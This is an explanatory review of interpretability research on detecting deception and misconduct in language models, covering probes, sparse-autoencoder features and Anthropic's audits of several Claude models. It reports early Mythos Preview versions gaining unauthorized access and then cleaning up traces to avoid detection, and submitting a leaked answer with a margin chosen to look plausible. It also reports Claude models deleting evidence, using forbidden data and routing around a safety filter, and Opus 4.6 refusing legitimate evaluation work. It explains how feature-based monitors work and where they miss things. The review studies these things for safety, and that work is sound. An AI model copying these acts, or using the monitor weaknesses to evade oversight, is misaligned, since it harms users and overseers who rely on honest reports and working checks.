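Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activity, $\mathbf{w}$ is a direction learned from examples labelled honest or deceptive, $b$ is an offset, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. A probe learns the one direction that best separates the two labels, so it should separate them better than an SAE feature does. In Among Us, probes trained on a separate set of honest and dishonest examples scored 0.99 at detecting deception by another model, Phi-4.

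However, probes can fail badly on kinds of lies they weren't trained on. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on 1,000 examples from a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four other kinds of lies told by Gemma-2-27B. One version used the model's raw activity and another used its SAE features. The last column gives the score of a probe trained on part of each test's own data, using activity recorded after a follow-up question.

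| Kind of lie | Raw activity | SAE features | Trained on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows a user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Wrong answers to questions on dangerous topics | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Denying that it has dangerous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

Switching to SAE features made little difference. Both versions were close to chance on two of the tests, and on the last one they scored the lies as more honest than the truth. The probes in the last column did much better, so the model's activity contains information about most of these lies. But a probe trained on one kind of lie often doesn't work on another.

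More varied training data seems to help a lot. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, assembled 163,016 labelled transcripts and trained larger probes that read several layers and many tokens at once. In their most demanding test, two models deny having the same hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely, and the transcripts look so alike that nobody could tell from reading them which model is lying. The probe scored 0.995. At one setting, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

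No study of individual deception features includes a test this strict. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the probe mostly on easier cases, in which a model contradicts something stated earlier in the conversation. An earlier team had found probes ineffective at detecting hidden goals of this kind, so the improvement is recent.

Even a good probe doesn't reveal what makes a model lie. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke down a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B into SAE features while the model was instructed to answer falsely. Only about 12% of the features most closely aligned with the probe were also among those the model's answer was most sensitive to. Removing these shared features flipped up to 27% of the answers, while removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%. Neither kind of removal corrects lying. In one test, removing shared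 features changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only 4 the other way, and the model became no more accurate.

### What features offer without labelled examples

The main argument for features is that an SAE needs no labelled examples of lying. Developers can collect plenty of simple lies, but they have few confirmed cases of a model hiding its own aims, and a probe may fail on a kind of deceit that nobody thought to include in its training data. *Telling FIBS* weakens this argument because its probe, trained mostly on simple lies, still detected hidden goals.

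A probe can catch a model lying about a hidden goal only if someone already suspects the goal and asks about it. Features still have one clear advantage here, because a list of active features can suggest what to ask. One researcher came across the reward-model documents this way in 90 minutes, and the agent in *AuditBench* came to suspect that the model it was auditing had a view on AI regulation. An auditor could use features to form a suspicion and then use a probe to check the model's denial.

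Using features to detect the lie itself has so far required labels too. Researchers found the two features that worked best in Among Us by comparing texts they had already labelled honest or dishonest.

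## Claude Sonnet 4.5: features for fiction, fakery and AI-safety writing during misconduct tests

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. In scenarios designed to elicit blackmail, sabotage or fraud, it behaved far better than earlier Claude models, but it also often wrote that the scenario looked like a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model, describes an attempt to find out how much of the good behaviour resulted from the model treating the scenarios as tests.

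Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness", whether the model states it or only represents it internally. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that an early version of Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. But when AISI directly asked it to distinguish tests from real use, it did about as well as its predecessors. Sonnet 4.5 therefore seems more willing to mention that it might be in a test, but no better at recognizing one. Apollo Research, a nonprofit evaluator, also saw the model state this awareness often, and said it could not rule out that the awareness partly caused the low deception rate it measured.

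Testers can discard runs in which a model writes that it suspects a test, but that helps only if the model always writes down such suspicions. Anthropic therefore also examined Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity, in what it believed was the first audit of this kind on a leading model before release.

### Features that rose during training

Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of a model snapshot saved partway through post-training. It then compared each feature's average activation in an early snapshot and in the final model, using eight sets of prompts. Four sets tested for misconduct, and the others included ordinary chat questions and pretraining documents.

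Three of the features that rose on the misconduct tests relate to things that aren't genuine. "Fake or suspicious content" fires on false statements and made-up terms. "Fictional content and entities" makes the word "fictional" more likely. "Machine-generated text" fires on boilerplate and nonsense, and makes "lorem", the first word of a standard placeholder text, more likely. A fourth feature, "Rationalism and AI safety", fires on discussions of AI safety and on text about the rationalist movement, a community centred on the forum LessWrong. The table gives each feature's rank among the ten that rose most, or a dash if it was not among them.

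| Feature | Tempting scenarios | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |

None of the four reached the top ten on ordinary chat questions or on a test for flattery.

The results for the tempting scenarios are the most informative, because for these Anthropic measured activity only on the prompt. On the other three tests the average included the model's response, so a feature's activity could rise only because the final model wrote more about tests. However, an AI had written the tempting scenarios, so the feature for machine-generated text was active on text that was in fact machine-generated. Anthropic had also used very similar scenarios in training, so the model may have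 learned to recognise this family in particular.

Many of the features that rose have no obvious connection to fakery, such as those for colons in data files. A feature for sexual role-play rose the most on the financial-crime test and ranked in the top ten on two others, but Anthropic did not include it in the experiments that followed.

Two other features became less active on the misconduct tests. One fires on mystical-sounding AI characters, many of them harmful, and the other on jailbreak prompts that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic took this as a sign that training had suppressed bad AI characters and genuinely improved the model. If so, the model's suspicion that the tests were fake is only one reason for its better behaviour.

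### Why a blackmail test might activate "Rationalism and AI safety"

This feature had the second-largest increase on the blackmail test, in which the model works as an assistant at a fictional company and learns that it could avoid a shutdown by blackmailing an executive. Anthropic published the start of one such prompt, a series of company emails, and marked the tokens where the features were active. All four features fire on it, so they respond to the scenario and not only to the model's later remarks about tests.

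A likely explanation is that the test scenario resembles writing about AI risk. An AI in an ordinary office would rarely face replacement, hold a damaging secret about the person responsible and have a chance to use it. Such situations are common in discussions of AI risk, and many of the people who write these discussions also design safety tests.

Sonnet 4.5 may even have read about the test it was taking. Anthropic introduced its blackmail scenarios when it released Sonnet 4 in May 2025, and Sonnet 4.5's training data included public web text up to July 2025.

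The feature could also be broader than its label, since it promotes the word "Reddit" as well as "AI". Perhaps it fires on any long description of an AI with a job and something to lose. Anthropic could check this by removing the threat or the secret from the emails and measuring the feature again.

Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, a news article on the audit, says the model learned to avoid behaviour that AI safety researchers dislike. The feature's rise is compatible with that, but it shows only that the model represents the topic more strongly. Steering can test whether the representation affects what the model does.

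### The inhibition experiment

Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 on 100 of the tempting scenarios, in which the model works as an AI agent, reads company emails and gets an opportunity to do something wrong for its own benefit. Without steering, the model voiced suspicion of a test in over 80% of them and misbehaved in none.

The team then steered against 14 directions. Ten were SAE features, including the four in the table and six for related ideas such as fantasy, hypothetical situations, tests from fate or God, and living in a simulation. The other four were steering vectors, each made from a single pair of prompts. One pair was "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" instead of "fictional". Two other pairs contrasted an assistant in a test with an assistant in an ordinary conversation or with no description.

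As in the GPT-4o experiments, the push did not depend on whether the feature was active. It had the same length for all ten SAE features. The team used trial and error to find the strength that had the largest effect while leaving the text coherent, and discarded garbled responses.

Inhibiting any of the 14 directions made the model voice suspicion less often. Inhibiting the most effective ones raised the misconduct rate to 8–9%, while most of the others left it at zero or raised it to 1–5%. Steering with ten random SAE features at the same strength reduced suspicion less and produced no misconduct. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4, without steering, misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios.

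The results for the random features make it unlikely that a strong push in just any direction would have made the model misbehave. One or two bad responses in 100 would be weak evidence about a single direction, but the random features together produced none in roughly 1,000. They are a less well matched control for the four prompt-pair directions, because the team did not scale those to a standard length.

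In one scenario, the model has been sharing its company's techniques with students and learns that a compliance scan is coming. A maintenance window would let it delete the evidence without leaving a record. Without steering, the model refused and promised to be open about its situation. When a direction for undergoing a test was inhibited, it did its routine work and then deleted the files.

The unsteered model may have refused partly because it recognized the test, though it did not mention one. But the steered model also deleted the files without discussing the decision, which is unusual when Claude models misbehave in these scenarios. Anthropic thought the steering might have put the model into a mode where it takes every available action, or might just have impaired its reasoning.

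### Other tests, and longer conversations

The effect was much weaker on two of the company's other tests.

| Test | Suspicion voiced, unsteered | Misconduct, unsteered | Highest misconduct with inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting scenarios | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few percent |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Inhibiting the features raised Sonnet 4.5's misconduct most of the way to Sonnet 4's level on the tempting scenarios, but raised it very little on the sabotage test. In that test, only one or a few of the 50 steered responses were bad, while Sonnet 4 misbehaved over 40% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 had said it suspected a test in every unsteered sabotage run, so how often a model mentions a test is evidently a poor guide to how much its behaviour depends on noticing one.

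The financial-crime result is the most reassuring of the three. The model rarely voiced suspicion there, never misbehaved, and kept behaving well whichever direction the team inhibited. The simplest explanation is that the model would not commit the crime whether or not it recognized the test, though the steering may have left some other form of recognition in place.

Steering made an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehave more easily than the final model. Even without steering, the snapshot voiced suspicion of being tested less often and occasionally misbehaved. Inhibiting some directions made it behave worse than Sonnet 4 in scenarios that offered a temptation to misbehave. The later training therefore seems to have improved the model's behaviour in ways that did not depend on recognising tests.

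The team also steered the model in longer conversations, where another AI played the user or ran the simulated workplace. These tests used 50 sets of instructions and weaker steering, because the original strength made the model incoherent over many turns. Inhibiting "Fake or suspicious content", or the direction for fictional as opposed to real scenarios, increased several kinds of bad behaviour much more than random features did. No setting produced more concerning behaviour than Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1 showed without steering.

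In one of these conversations, the model had to train a content filter and could access user data marked "Do Not Use". Without steering, it left the data out. With the fakery feature inhibited, it wrote that it was violating the policy and used the data anyway to get a better score. In another conversation, it managed a mine whose runoff was poisoning villages downstream. Without steering, it called the scenario a test and refused to take part. With the same feature inhibited, it kept production going and described the villagers' health as a "manageable trade-off".

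### A thousand samples without steering

All of these results come from pushing the model into an unusual state. To find out whether the features matter in ordinary operation, Anthropic took ten samples from each of the 100 tempting scenarios and checked whether their activation predicted behaviour. It had to use the earlier snapshot because the final model voiced suspicion so often that too few samples without it remained.

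The four features modestly distinguished samples in which the model voiced suspicion from those in which it didn't. This is unsurprising, since a response that calls something fake presumably activates a feature for fakery. Among samples without voiced suspicion, the features predicted good or bad behaviour only slightly better than chance. Both predictions were even weaker when the team used activity on the prompt alone.

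Because the correlation is weak, the features may be one small influence among many, and they would be useless as a monitor for deciding which responses to trust. They could still have a larger constant effect, because a feature that is equally active in every scenario could improve behaviour everywhere without predicting which samples go wrong.

Open models show a similar gap between what a model represents and what it outputs. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found a direction in each of six models that separated test questions from real user messages better than chance. But a prompt's position along that direction barely predicted whether the model's output would mention a test. The correlations were below 0.19, and in four of the six models random directions predicted mentions at least as well. Steering three of the models along the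 direction still made their outputs mention tests more often.

### Why suspicion and good behaviour go together

The most worrying explanation is that Sonnet 4.5 behaves well in order to pass the tests. Evidence from other models suggests that recognising a test can change behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which Apollo and OpenAI edited a model's written reasoning. The model covertly misbehaved more often when they removed remarks about being in a test, and less often when they inserted such remarks.

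That does not establish a motive. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model that reacts to incidental quirks of a test from one that uses signs of a test to pursue different aims in different contexts. OpenAI, which calls reasoning about graders and oversight "metagaming", says it can be hard to tell whether a model does this for its own sake or as a means to something else.

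Several results are evidence against a hidden agenda in Sonnet 4.5. A model that was hiding its own goals should start to pursue them once it stops believing it is being tested. Anthropic mostly saw the steered model comply passively, either by following harmful instructions or by going along with the scenario. The file deletion comes closest to self-interest, but that scenario also set up the crime and provided the means. A strategic model would also have little reason to keep saying that it suspected a test.

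Anthropic adds that no features for deception or secrecy stood out among those that changed during training. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because deception features often did not activate in models that were plainly lying.

Anthropic favors the explanation that noticing a test reminds the model of its ethical principles. That fits the passive compliance, since a model less mindful of its principles might do as it was told. It also fits the ranking of "AI refusal and cautious response language" as second among the rising features on the tempting scenarios. But Anthropic did not test the explanation directly. One test would be to inhibit the fakery feature while stating the relevant principles in the prompt. If the model then behaved well again, a missing reminder would be a good explanation of the misconduct.

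Steering may also have weakened refusal independently of evaluation awareness. Anthropic considered whether its directions mixed the two, but thought this unlikely because neither the features' labels nor the prompt pairs mention good or bad conduct. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that argument in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They looked for individual neurons in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, whose activity changed when the model wrote that it might be in a test. Only 3 of the 147 sentences they used contained explicit refusals.

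But many of these neurons also pushed the model towards refusing. Holding them at their usual level nearly stopped the model from mentioning tests, and made it refuse harmful requests less often. When Feng and colleagues repeated this but kept the part of each neuron's output that lay along a refusal direction, about half of the lost refusals came back. The written remarks about tests accounted for only 4–10% of the drop in refusals. If Sonnet 4.5 is similar, a good part of its 8–9% could come from weakened refusal. The random features don't rule this out, because a random direction would rarely overlap much with a refusal direction.

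Making the tests more realistic avoids this problem. In its conversational audits, Anthropic added a filter that rejected implausible messages before they reached the model. Evaluation awareness fell by about 25%, while misaligned behaviour rose by only about 5%. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes further tests with more realistic settings. Sonnet 4.5 never sabotaged research in these tests, though it often refused to do the work.

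The *Case-Study* also separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the artificial surroundings. A strange request that makes the model wary in a test should also make it wary in real use, so the good behaviour would carry over. Only suspicion of the surroundings makes a test misleading. Anthropic's feature for fake or suspicious content could reflect either kind.

thezvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, argues that test recognition can't be the main cause, because the model also improved in situations that could easily occur in real use. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, offer some support. They asked models whether to replace one AI system with a slightly better one, first as the old system and then as the new one. Sonnet 4.5 argued for itself in both roles in 3.5% of cases, the lowest rate of 23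 models. In two models where the team suppressed evaluation awareness, the bias did not increase.

The evidence suggests that the model's behaviour did improve, but that its ability to recognise tests makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it is. How much larger depends heavily on the test, and Anthropic soon stopped relying on some of its own tests. In its report on Claude Haiku 4.5, released two weeks later, the company withheld full results from its blackmail, murder and financial-crime scenarios because that model so often recognised them as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025).

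### Recognising a story without acting it out

Sonnet 4.5 behaved best when it represented the scene as fictional or fake, and the misconduct appeared when Anthropic pushed it towards treating the scene as real. If models learn from stories how a cornered AI behaves, we might expect the opposite, because recognising such a story would lead them to act it out.

In GPT-4o, by contrast, adding features for fan fiction and narration made misaligned answers slightly more common. The two results are compatible if the features represent different things. Those in GPT-4o seem to represent a way of writing, so strengthening them makes the model write like a storyteller. A feature for fake content in Sonnet 4.5 represents a judgement about what the model is reading, and a reader who thinks a letter is fake is less likely to act on it.

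Post-training may also have changed how the model acts on that judgement. Anthropic suggests that earlier models may also have recognised the tests as fictional but "played along". This fits AISI's finding that Sonnet 4.5 was no better than its predecessors at identifying tests on request. Sonnet 4 may have continued the blackmail plot because it saw it as a story, while Sonnet 4.5 may have refused because it saw the plot as a trap. Anthropic could check this by inhibiting features for fiction in Sonnet 4. If the explanation is right, misconduct should fall rather than rise.

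## Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview: features active during concealment and rule-breaking

In Anthropic's main misconduct tests, the finished Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved only when researchers steered it. Early versions of two later models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, hid things or broke rules without steering. Anthropic examined which features were active while they did so.

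### Search results that Claude Opus 4.5 left out

Anthropic tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.5, which it released in November 2025, by having another AI play the user and invent the results of any tools. In one conversation, the simulated user asked Claude what it would most like to look up, and Claude searched the web for research into how systems like itself work. The other AI then supplied fake news stories about Anthropic shutting down its interpretability team amid a scandal. According to Claude's instructions, the user would not see search results. Claude replied that the field was making progress, presented this as a summary of recent developments, and left out the stories.

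In another conversation, Claude saw two versions of the same file because the tester made a formatting error. One contained harmless tips, and the other explained how to escape containment and avoid retraining. Claude told the user only about the tips.

Anthropic thinks both omissions came from training against prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions for a model in a web page or file. Such training teaches a model to ignore suspicious tool results. To check this, the company used an SAE with about 3 million features to examine the first conversation. A feature for prompt injections fired on the fake news stories, and one for ignoring prompt injections fired before Claude replied. A feature for "holding back one's true thoughts" was also active, and a feature for fake explanations became active as the reply went on.

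Anthropic concluded that Claude had correctly identified the stories as planted, which may be why it didn't mention them, and that it represented its own silence as a form of concealment or deception.

The evidence for the first conclusion is fairly good. The published part of the fake stories gives Claude no orders, so the prompt-injection feature wasn't just responding to the typical wording of an attack. Similar features also had the second and third largest increases during training on a test that asked Claude to mislead a user. Anthropic suggests the model may have learned to decline such requests by treating them like prompt injections.

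The second conclusion depends on how accurately the label "holding back one's true thoughts" describes the feature. Anthropic found the same combination of features in several ordinary training transcripts. In one, a planted instruction told Claude to write in capital letters, and Claude ignored it without comment. That is hardly deception, so the feature may respond to anything left unsaid, whether or not the omission misleads anyone. Anthropic still disliked the result, because it doesn't want training to teach a model behaviour that the model represents as concealment from the user. It saw no sign that the habit had spread to other kinds of deception.

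The company does not report steering these features, so it is unknown whether they helped cause the omission. As a second check, the company had the same model continue the transcripts by writing either the user's next message or a document analysing the conversation. In one continuation, the model wrote the user as a researcher who had planted the news stories. Of 30 analyses of that conversation, 12 described the omission as potentially uncooperative or deceptive.

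For the conversation about the file, none of the analyses mentioned the issue, but 5 of 10 simulated users were concerned. All 10 were concerned when the researchers began the user's message with "Why are you", though a message that starts this way is likely to be a complaint anyway. These results suggest that the model can recognise the omission as questionable when it reads the transcript afterwards. They are weaker evidence about what it represented while writing the reply.

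### A fraud feature that fires on role-play

One feature in Opus 4.5 fires on text about scams, often ones in which someone takes on a false identity, and makes the words "fake", "false" and "disguise" more likely. Anthropic found that it also fired when someone asked Claude to play a human character, including in a harmless exercise for call-centre staff. Deception features in Gemma and Llama had the opposite problem, often failing to fire while the model lied.

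In another case, the instructions did ask Claude to make people think they were talking to a real human, but the feature fired earlier, on a request to write "empathetic, professional emails".

Anthropic offered a benign explanation, that Claude might have been considering whether the role-play was deceptive so that it could refuse if it was. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude represented the role-play itself as deceptive, and it recommended explaining to models when role-play is acceptable. Another possibility is that the feature represents someone posing as someone else, as both actors and con artists do. In any of these cases, an alarm based on this feature would often go off during harmless customer-service practice.

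### Monitoring Claude Mythos Preview during training

In April 2026, Anthropic published its report on Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. Because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, the company gave it only to selected partners, for defensive security work. During training, Anthropic used SAE features to look for trouble on a larger scale than before:

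1. Choose concepts in advance, such as deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers didn't intend. Find features for them by comparing texts with and without each concept, and add notable features from earlier investigations.
2. Sample transcripts from post-training at intervals, and record each feature's highest activation in each transcript.
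3. Flag a transcript if this value reaches the 99th percentile of a comparison set.
4. Have a Claude model sort the flagged transcripts into clusters. Remove the clusters where the feature fired for uninteresting reasons, for example because the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction.
5. Filter the remaining clusters for worrying behaviour, and have people review the worst.

In symbols, if $a_i(x_t)$ is the activation of feature $i$ at token $t$ of a transcript $T$, the transcript gets a flag when

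$$\max_{t \in T} a_i(x_t) \ge q_i$$

where $q_i$ is the 99th percentile of the same maximum over the comparison set. Taking the maximum avoids a problem with averages, which can hide a short lie in a long conversation. The drawback is that a long transcript has more chances to reach the threshold.

The number of flags is a poor measure of how often a model misbehaves. If the training transcripts resemble the comparison set, each feature flags about 1% of them however well the model behaves. If 50 features fired independently, about 39% of transcripts ($1 - 0.99^{50}$) would get at least one flag. Real features overlap, so the true share would be lower, but the fourth and fifth steps clearly do much of the filtering. Those steps rely on a model reading the text, so the value of the features depends on how many bad cases that model would have missed without them.

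Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that it found through this monitoring, but never used the features as a direct training signal. Rewarding a model for keeping a deception feature inactive might teach it to deceive without activating the feature.

### Features that fired without the words

In one episode found through the monitoring, Mythos Preview searched the computer for files about how its work would be scored, and found them. A feature for "strategic manipulation" was active during the search. In another, the model couldn't finish a browser task with the tools it had, so it worked around their limits. Features for "snooping and stealthy investigation" and "security bypass" were active as it did so.

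A third episode looks more innocent. The model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. A feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered this. Anthropic accepted the result as a valid solution but worried about rewarding it. Reinforcing an action that a model represents as wrong could lead it to misbehave in other ways, much as training on bad medical advice made GPT-4o malicious in general. Alternatively, the feature may be broader than its label and cover any awkward departure from instructions.

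Anthropic also examined sessions in which the model pursued a user's goal too aggressively. In one, a safety filter blocked the model from adding a dangerous permission setting to a program. The model agreed that the block was correct, then planned to leave room for the user to add the setting later. As it wrote this plan, features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation fired, although it mentioned none of these in the plan.

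This is good evidence that the features respond to more than particular words, though they may still have been picking up the earlier part of the session, in which the model had just acknowledged breaking a rule. Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, an earlier version of the model trained to describe the model's internal activity in writing. The descriptions presented the plan as legitimate and included the phrase "deferring the flag to the user is the right call". Anthropic therefore concluded that the features showed that the model was getting around a check, but not that it considered this wrong. The filter caught the second attempt too, and the model then wrote an acceptable program.

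In another session, a user asked for a signed code change, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. When the user objected that it had signed changes before, the model began searching for credentials it hadn't been given. A feature for risky code was active intermittently and peaked when the model proposed its most intrusive step. Features for persisting after failure and changing approach were also active. Another feature, which fires on words like "jackpot", grew stronger as the model made progress. Anthropic speculates that the drive to finish the user's task outweighed the model's assessment of the risk.

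### Two cover-ups

In rare cases, early versions of Mythos Preview broke a rule and then tried to hide it. Anthropic published two of these cases and says it has not seen this behaviour in the final version.

In one case, the model needed to edit files it didn't have permission to edit. It found a way to get unauthorized access, which it called "sneaky", while features for backdoors and malware were active. It also set the workaround to disable itself after running. The model gave a technically plausible reason for this in a code comment, but features for strategic manipulation were active during the clean-up, and the activation verbalizer described this step as "cleanup to avoid detection".

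Features could be most useful in cases like this, where the text contains an innocent explanation but the internal evidence suggests a guilty one. However, code that removes its own traces is common in writing about hacking, so a concealment feature might fire on such code regardless of its purpose. It would help to know whether the same features fire when the model reads similar code written for a harmless purpose.

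In the other case, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it ran a search that was too broad and saw the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which Anthropic took as a sign that this was an accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and having privileged information became strongly active. The model submitted the leaked figure without saying where it came from, and widened its margin of error so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active as it did this.

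The model's written reasoning had already revealed what it was doing, so the features add only some confirmation at that point. The change in feature activity between the accidental search and what followed is more informative, because it suggests that the features responded to how the model used the answer and not just to the forbidden records in general. However, an inactive feature is weak evidence that the model did nothing wrong.

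The features Anthropic describes in all these episodes represent particular acts and attitudes, such as snooping, cheating, hiding something or feeling guilty, and none represents rogue AI or takeover. A model can apparently break rules while pursuing an ordinary task without activating the features one would expect from stories about robots, or at least without activating them strongly enough for Anthropic to mention. Anthropic also ran the analyses on various early versions of Mythos Preview, and says the aggressive behaviour was less frequent and less severe in the final version.

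### Why strengthening a bad feature can stop bad behaviour

The simplest prediction is that strengthening a feature for risky code makes a model take more risks and inhibiting it makes the model take fewer. Anthropic tested this on the search for credentials. It cut off the transcript, had the model continue it many times at different steering strengths, and used another model to judge whether the model kept searching.

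Inhibiting and amplifying the feature both reduced the search. When the researchers inhibited it, the model didn't consider the intrusive step and did the task by ordinary means. When they amplified it, the model often flagged the task as unsafe and declined to continue. This happened well below the strengths at which the model's output starts to break down.

In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the misconduct, and refusals became dominant only at higher strengths. Anthropic has published the curve for the credentials case but not for these settings.

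Anthropic's explanation is that such features have a "dual role", representing both a forbidden action and the fact that it is bad. A small push makes the idea of the action more available, so the model is more likely to act on it. A larger push also makes the badness more prominent, which triggers a guilt or refusal response strong enough to stop the model from acting.

This amounts to saying that misconduct requires two things, having the idea and not refusing:

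$$P(\text{act}) = P(\text{idea}) \times \big(1 - P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{idea})\big)$$

The table uses invented numbers to show how one mechanism could produce both patterns.

| Situation | Steering | Has the idea | Refuses if it has the idea | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea already likely | Inhibited | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| | None | 80% | 10% | 72% |
| | Strongly amplified | 95% | 90% | 9.5% |
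| Idea unlikely | None | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| | Moderately amplified | 50% | 30% | 35% |
| | Strongly amplified | 90% | 95% | 4.5% |

When the idea is already likely, amplification can't make it much likelier and mainly increases refusals. This may be why the credentials case showed no rise, since the user's complaint had already made the model more likely to search. When the idea is unlikely, moderate amplification can do real harm before refusals rise enough to prevent it.

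As support, Anthropic compared the risky-code feature's direction with its emotion vectors. The ten most similar vectors were all for unpleasant and agitated emotions. The top three, "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", each had a cosine of 0.13. This overlap is small but probably not due to chance. Anthropic has not said how many dimensions the model's activity has, but if it were 4,096, two random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.016. The ten vectors presumably resemble one another, so they provide much less evidence than ten independent matches would. Anthropic does not report the same comparison for a feature of *safe* code, or a test of whether an unrelated feature at the same strength would also cause refusals.

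Still, the explanation fits another result. Anthropic steered the model with many emotions, personality traits and SAE features to see how they affected destructive actions, such as deleting files nobody had asked it to delete. The three groups with reliable effects were all emotions or personality traits. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model think less before acting and take more destructive actions. Steering towards frustration or paranoia, or towards a cautious or perfectionist personality, had the opposite effect. In both studies, a more unpleasant state seems to have made the model more careful.

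The dual role complicates attempts to make a model safer by turning off its bad features. The same feature may help a model detect that it is about to do something wrong, just as a feature for drugs and crime seems to have helped Claude 3 Sonnet refuse a request. Steering at a single strength would hide this, because the risky-code feature would look like a safety feature if it were only amplified strongly and like a cause of misconduct if it were only inhibited.

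### Features that changed in post-training

To see where the misconduct came from, Anthropic took transcripts in which Mythos Preview had misbehaved, cut them off just before the bad action, and had both the pretrained model and the final, post-trained model continue them. Cheating on tasks and overeager behaviour were more common in the post-trained model, while deception and destructive actions were somewhat less common. The comparison is rough because the post-trained model had written the lead-up to each bad action, and the pretrained model may have been continuing that pattern.

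The researchers then tried to trace these changes to features and mostly failed. They found no clear correlation between how much a feature's activation shifted over post-training and the effect of steering it. In GPT-4o, too, the features whose activation rose most after training on bad advice were mostly not the ones that could produce misconduct. In Mythos Preview, the effect of steering a given feature also often changed during post-training, so a feature that encourages an action in an early version may do something else in a later one, even if it is equally active in both.

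In some cases, a plain text search of the training data worked better. Anthropic looked for key phrases and commands from the bad behaviour and found training data that had reinforced very similar behaviour. It concluded that at least some of the misconduct may be better understood as a directly learned habit than as the result of a general change inside the model.

### Awareness or intent

That a model knows it is hiding something and that it intends to hide it are separate claims, and a concealment feature firing at the time is not enough to establish both. Anthropic's investigation of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, includes a case where only one of them is true.

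Anthropic noticed that Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported the results of its tools. In one example, a tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, and Claude told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features for deception were active, so the researchers looked for an intention to deceive. They traced which features had contributed to the number and found instead that Claude had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this answer influenced its output more than the tool's result did.

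The deception features fired after Claude had written 491, the corrected answer. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it produced doubts such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Anthropic concluded that Claude had not intended to deceive but recognised its statement as misleading after making it. A monitor that reported only "deception feature active" would not have distinguished this from planned deception. To do that, it would also have to show whether the feature fired before or after the false statement and whether it helped cause it.

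Features can also represent someone else's conduct. Opus 4.6 refused to help with a legitimate project to make safety tests more realistic, saying that the work would undermine safety evaluations. This reason made little sense because the project was meant to improve those evaluations, and Anthropic worried that it was a cover story. Features for deceptive and harmful behaviour were active, but they first activated on the part of the user's request about keeping a model from recognising that it was being evaluated. No new features for false excuses activated when Claude gave its reason. Anthropic interpreted the active features as representing Claude's view of the request rather than Claude's own plans.

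The same caution applies to Mythos Preview. In the credentials case, Anthropic found signs that the model represented its actions as unsafe or over the line, but no clear evidence that it represented them as wrong. The dual-role result also counts against reading such a feature as a sign of bad intent, because strengthening the feature could make the model stop. An active concealment feature is decent evidence that the model represents something in the situation as concealment, but not that the model intends to conceal anything.

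Awareness of breaking a rule, even without intent, seems reason enough to worry about the cover-ups, where early versions of Mythos Preview also tried to avoid being noticed. A person who knowingly breaks a rule is usually more blameworthy than one who doesn't know about it, whatever the motive. This argument is less convincing for the emptied files, where the feature for guilt activated on something harmless.

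### Features and readings about AI itself in later models

Anthropic's later reports contain a few results closer to the idea of rogue AI. In Claude Opus 4.5, a feature for "AI goal-directed behavior and instrumental convergence" fired very often on one of the instructions used in training. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek the same means, such as money and power. But the instruction was to score as highly as possible on the grading criteria, so the feature may only be responding to a description of an AI maximising something.

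During Opus 4.6's training, features for AIs in science fiction became less active on tests for blackmail, sabotage and crime. Anthropic suggests that the model came to associate these scenarios less with science fiction. In Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, a feature for writing about AI safety had become more active during training on some of the same kinds of test. Both models behaved well on these tests, so whether such a feature becomes more or less active is evidently a poor guide to behaviour.

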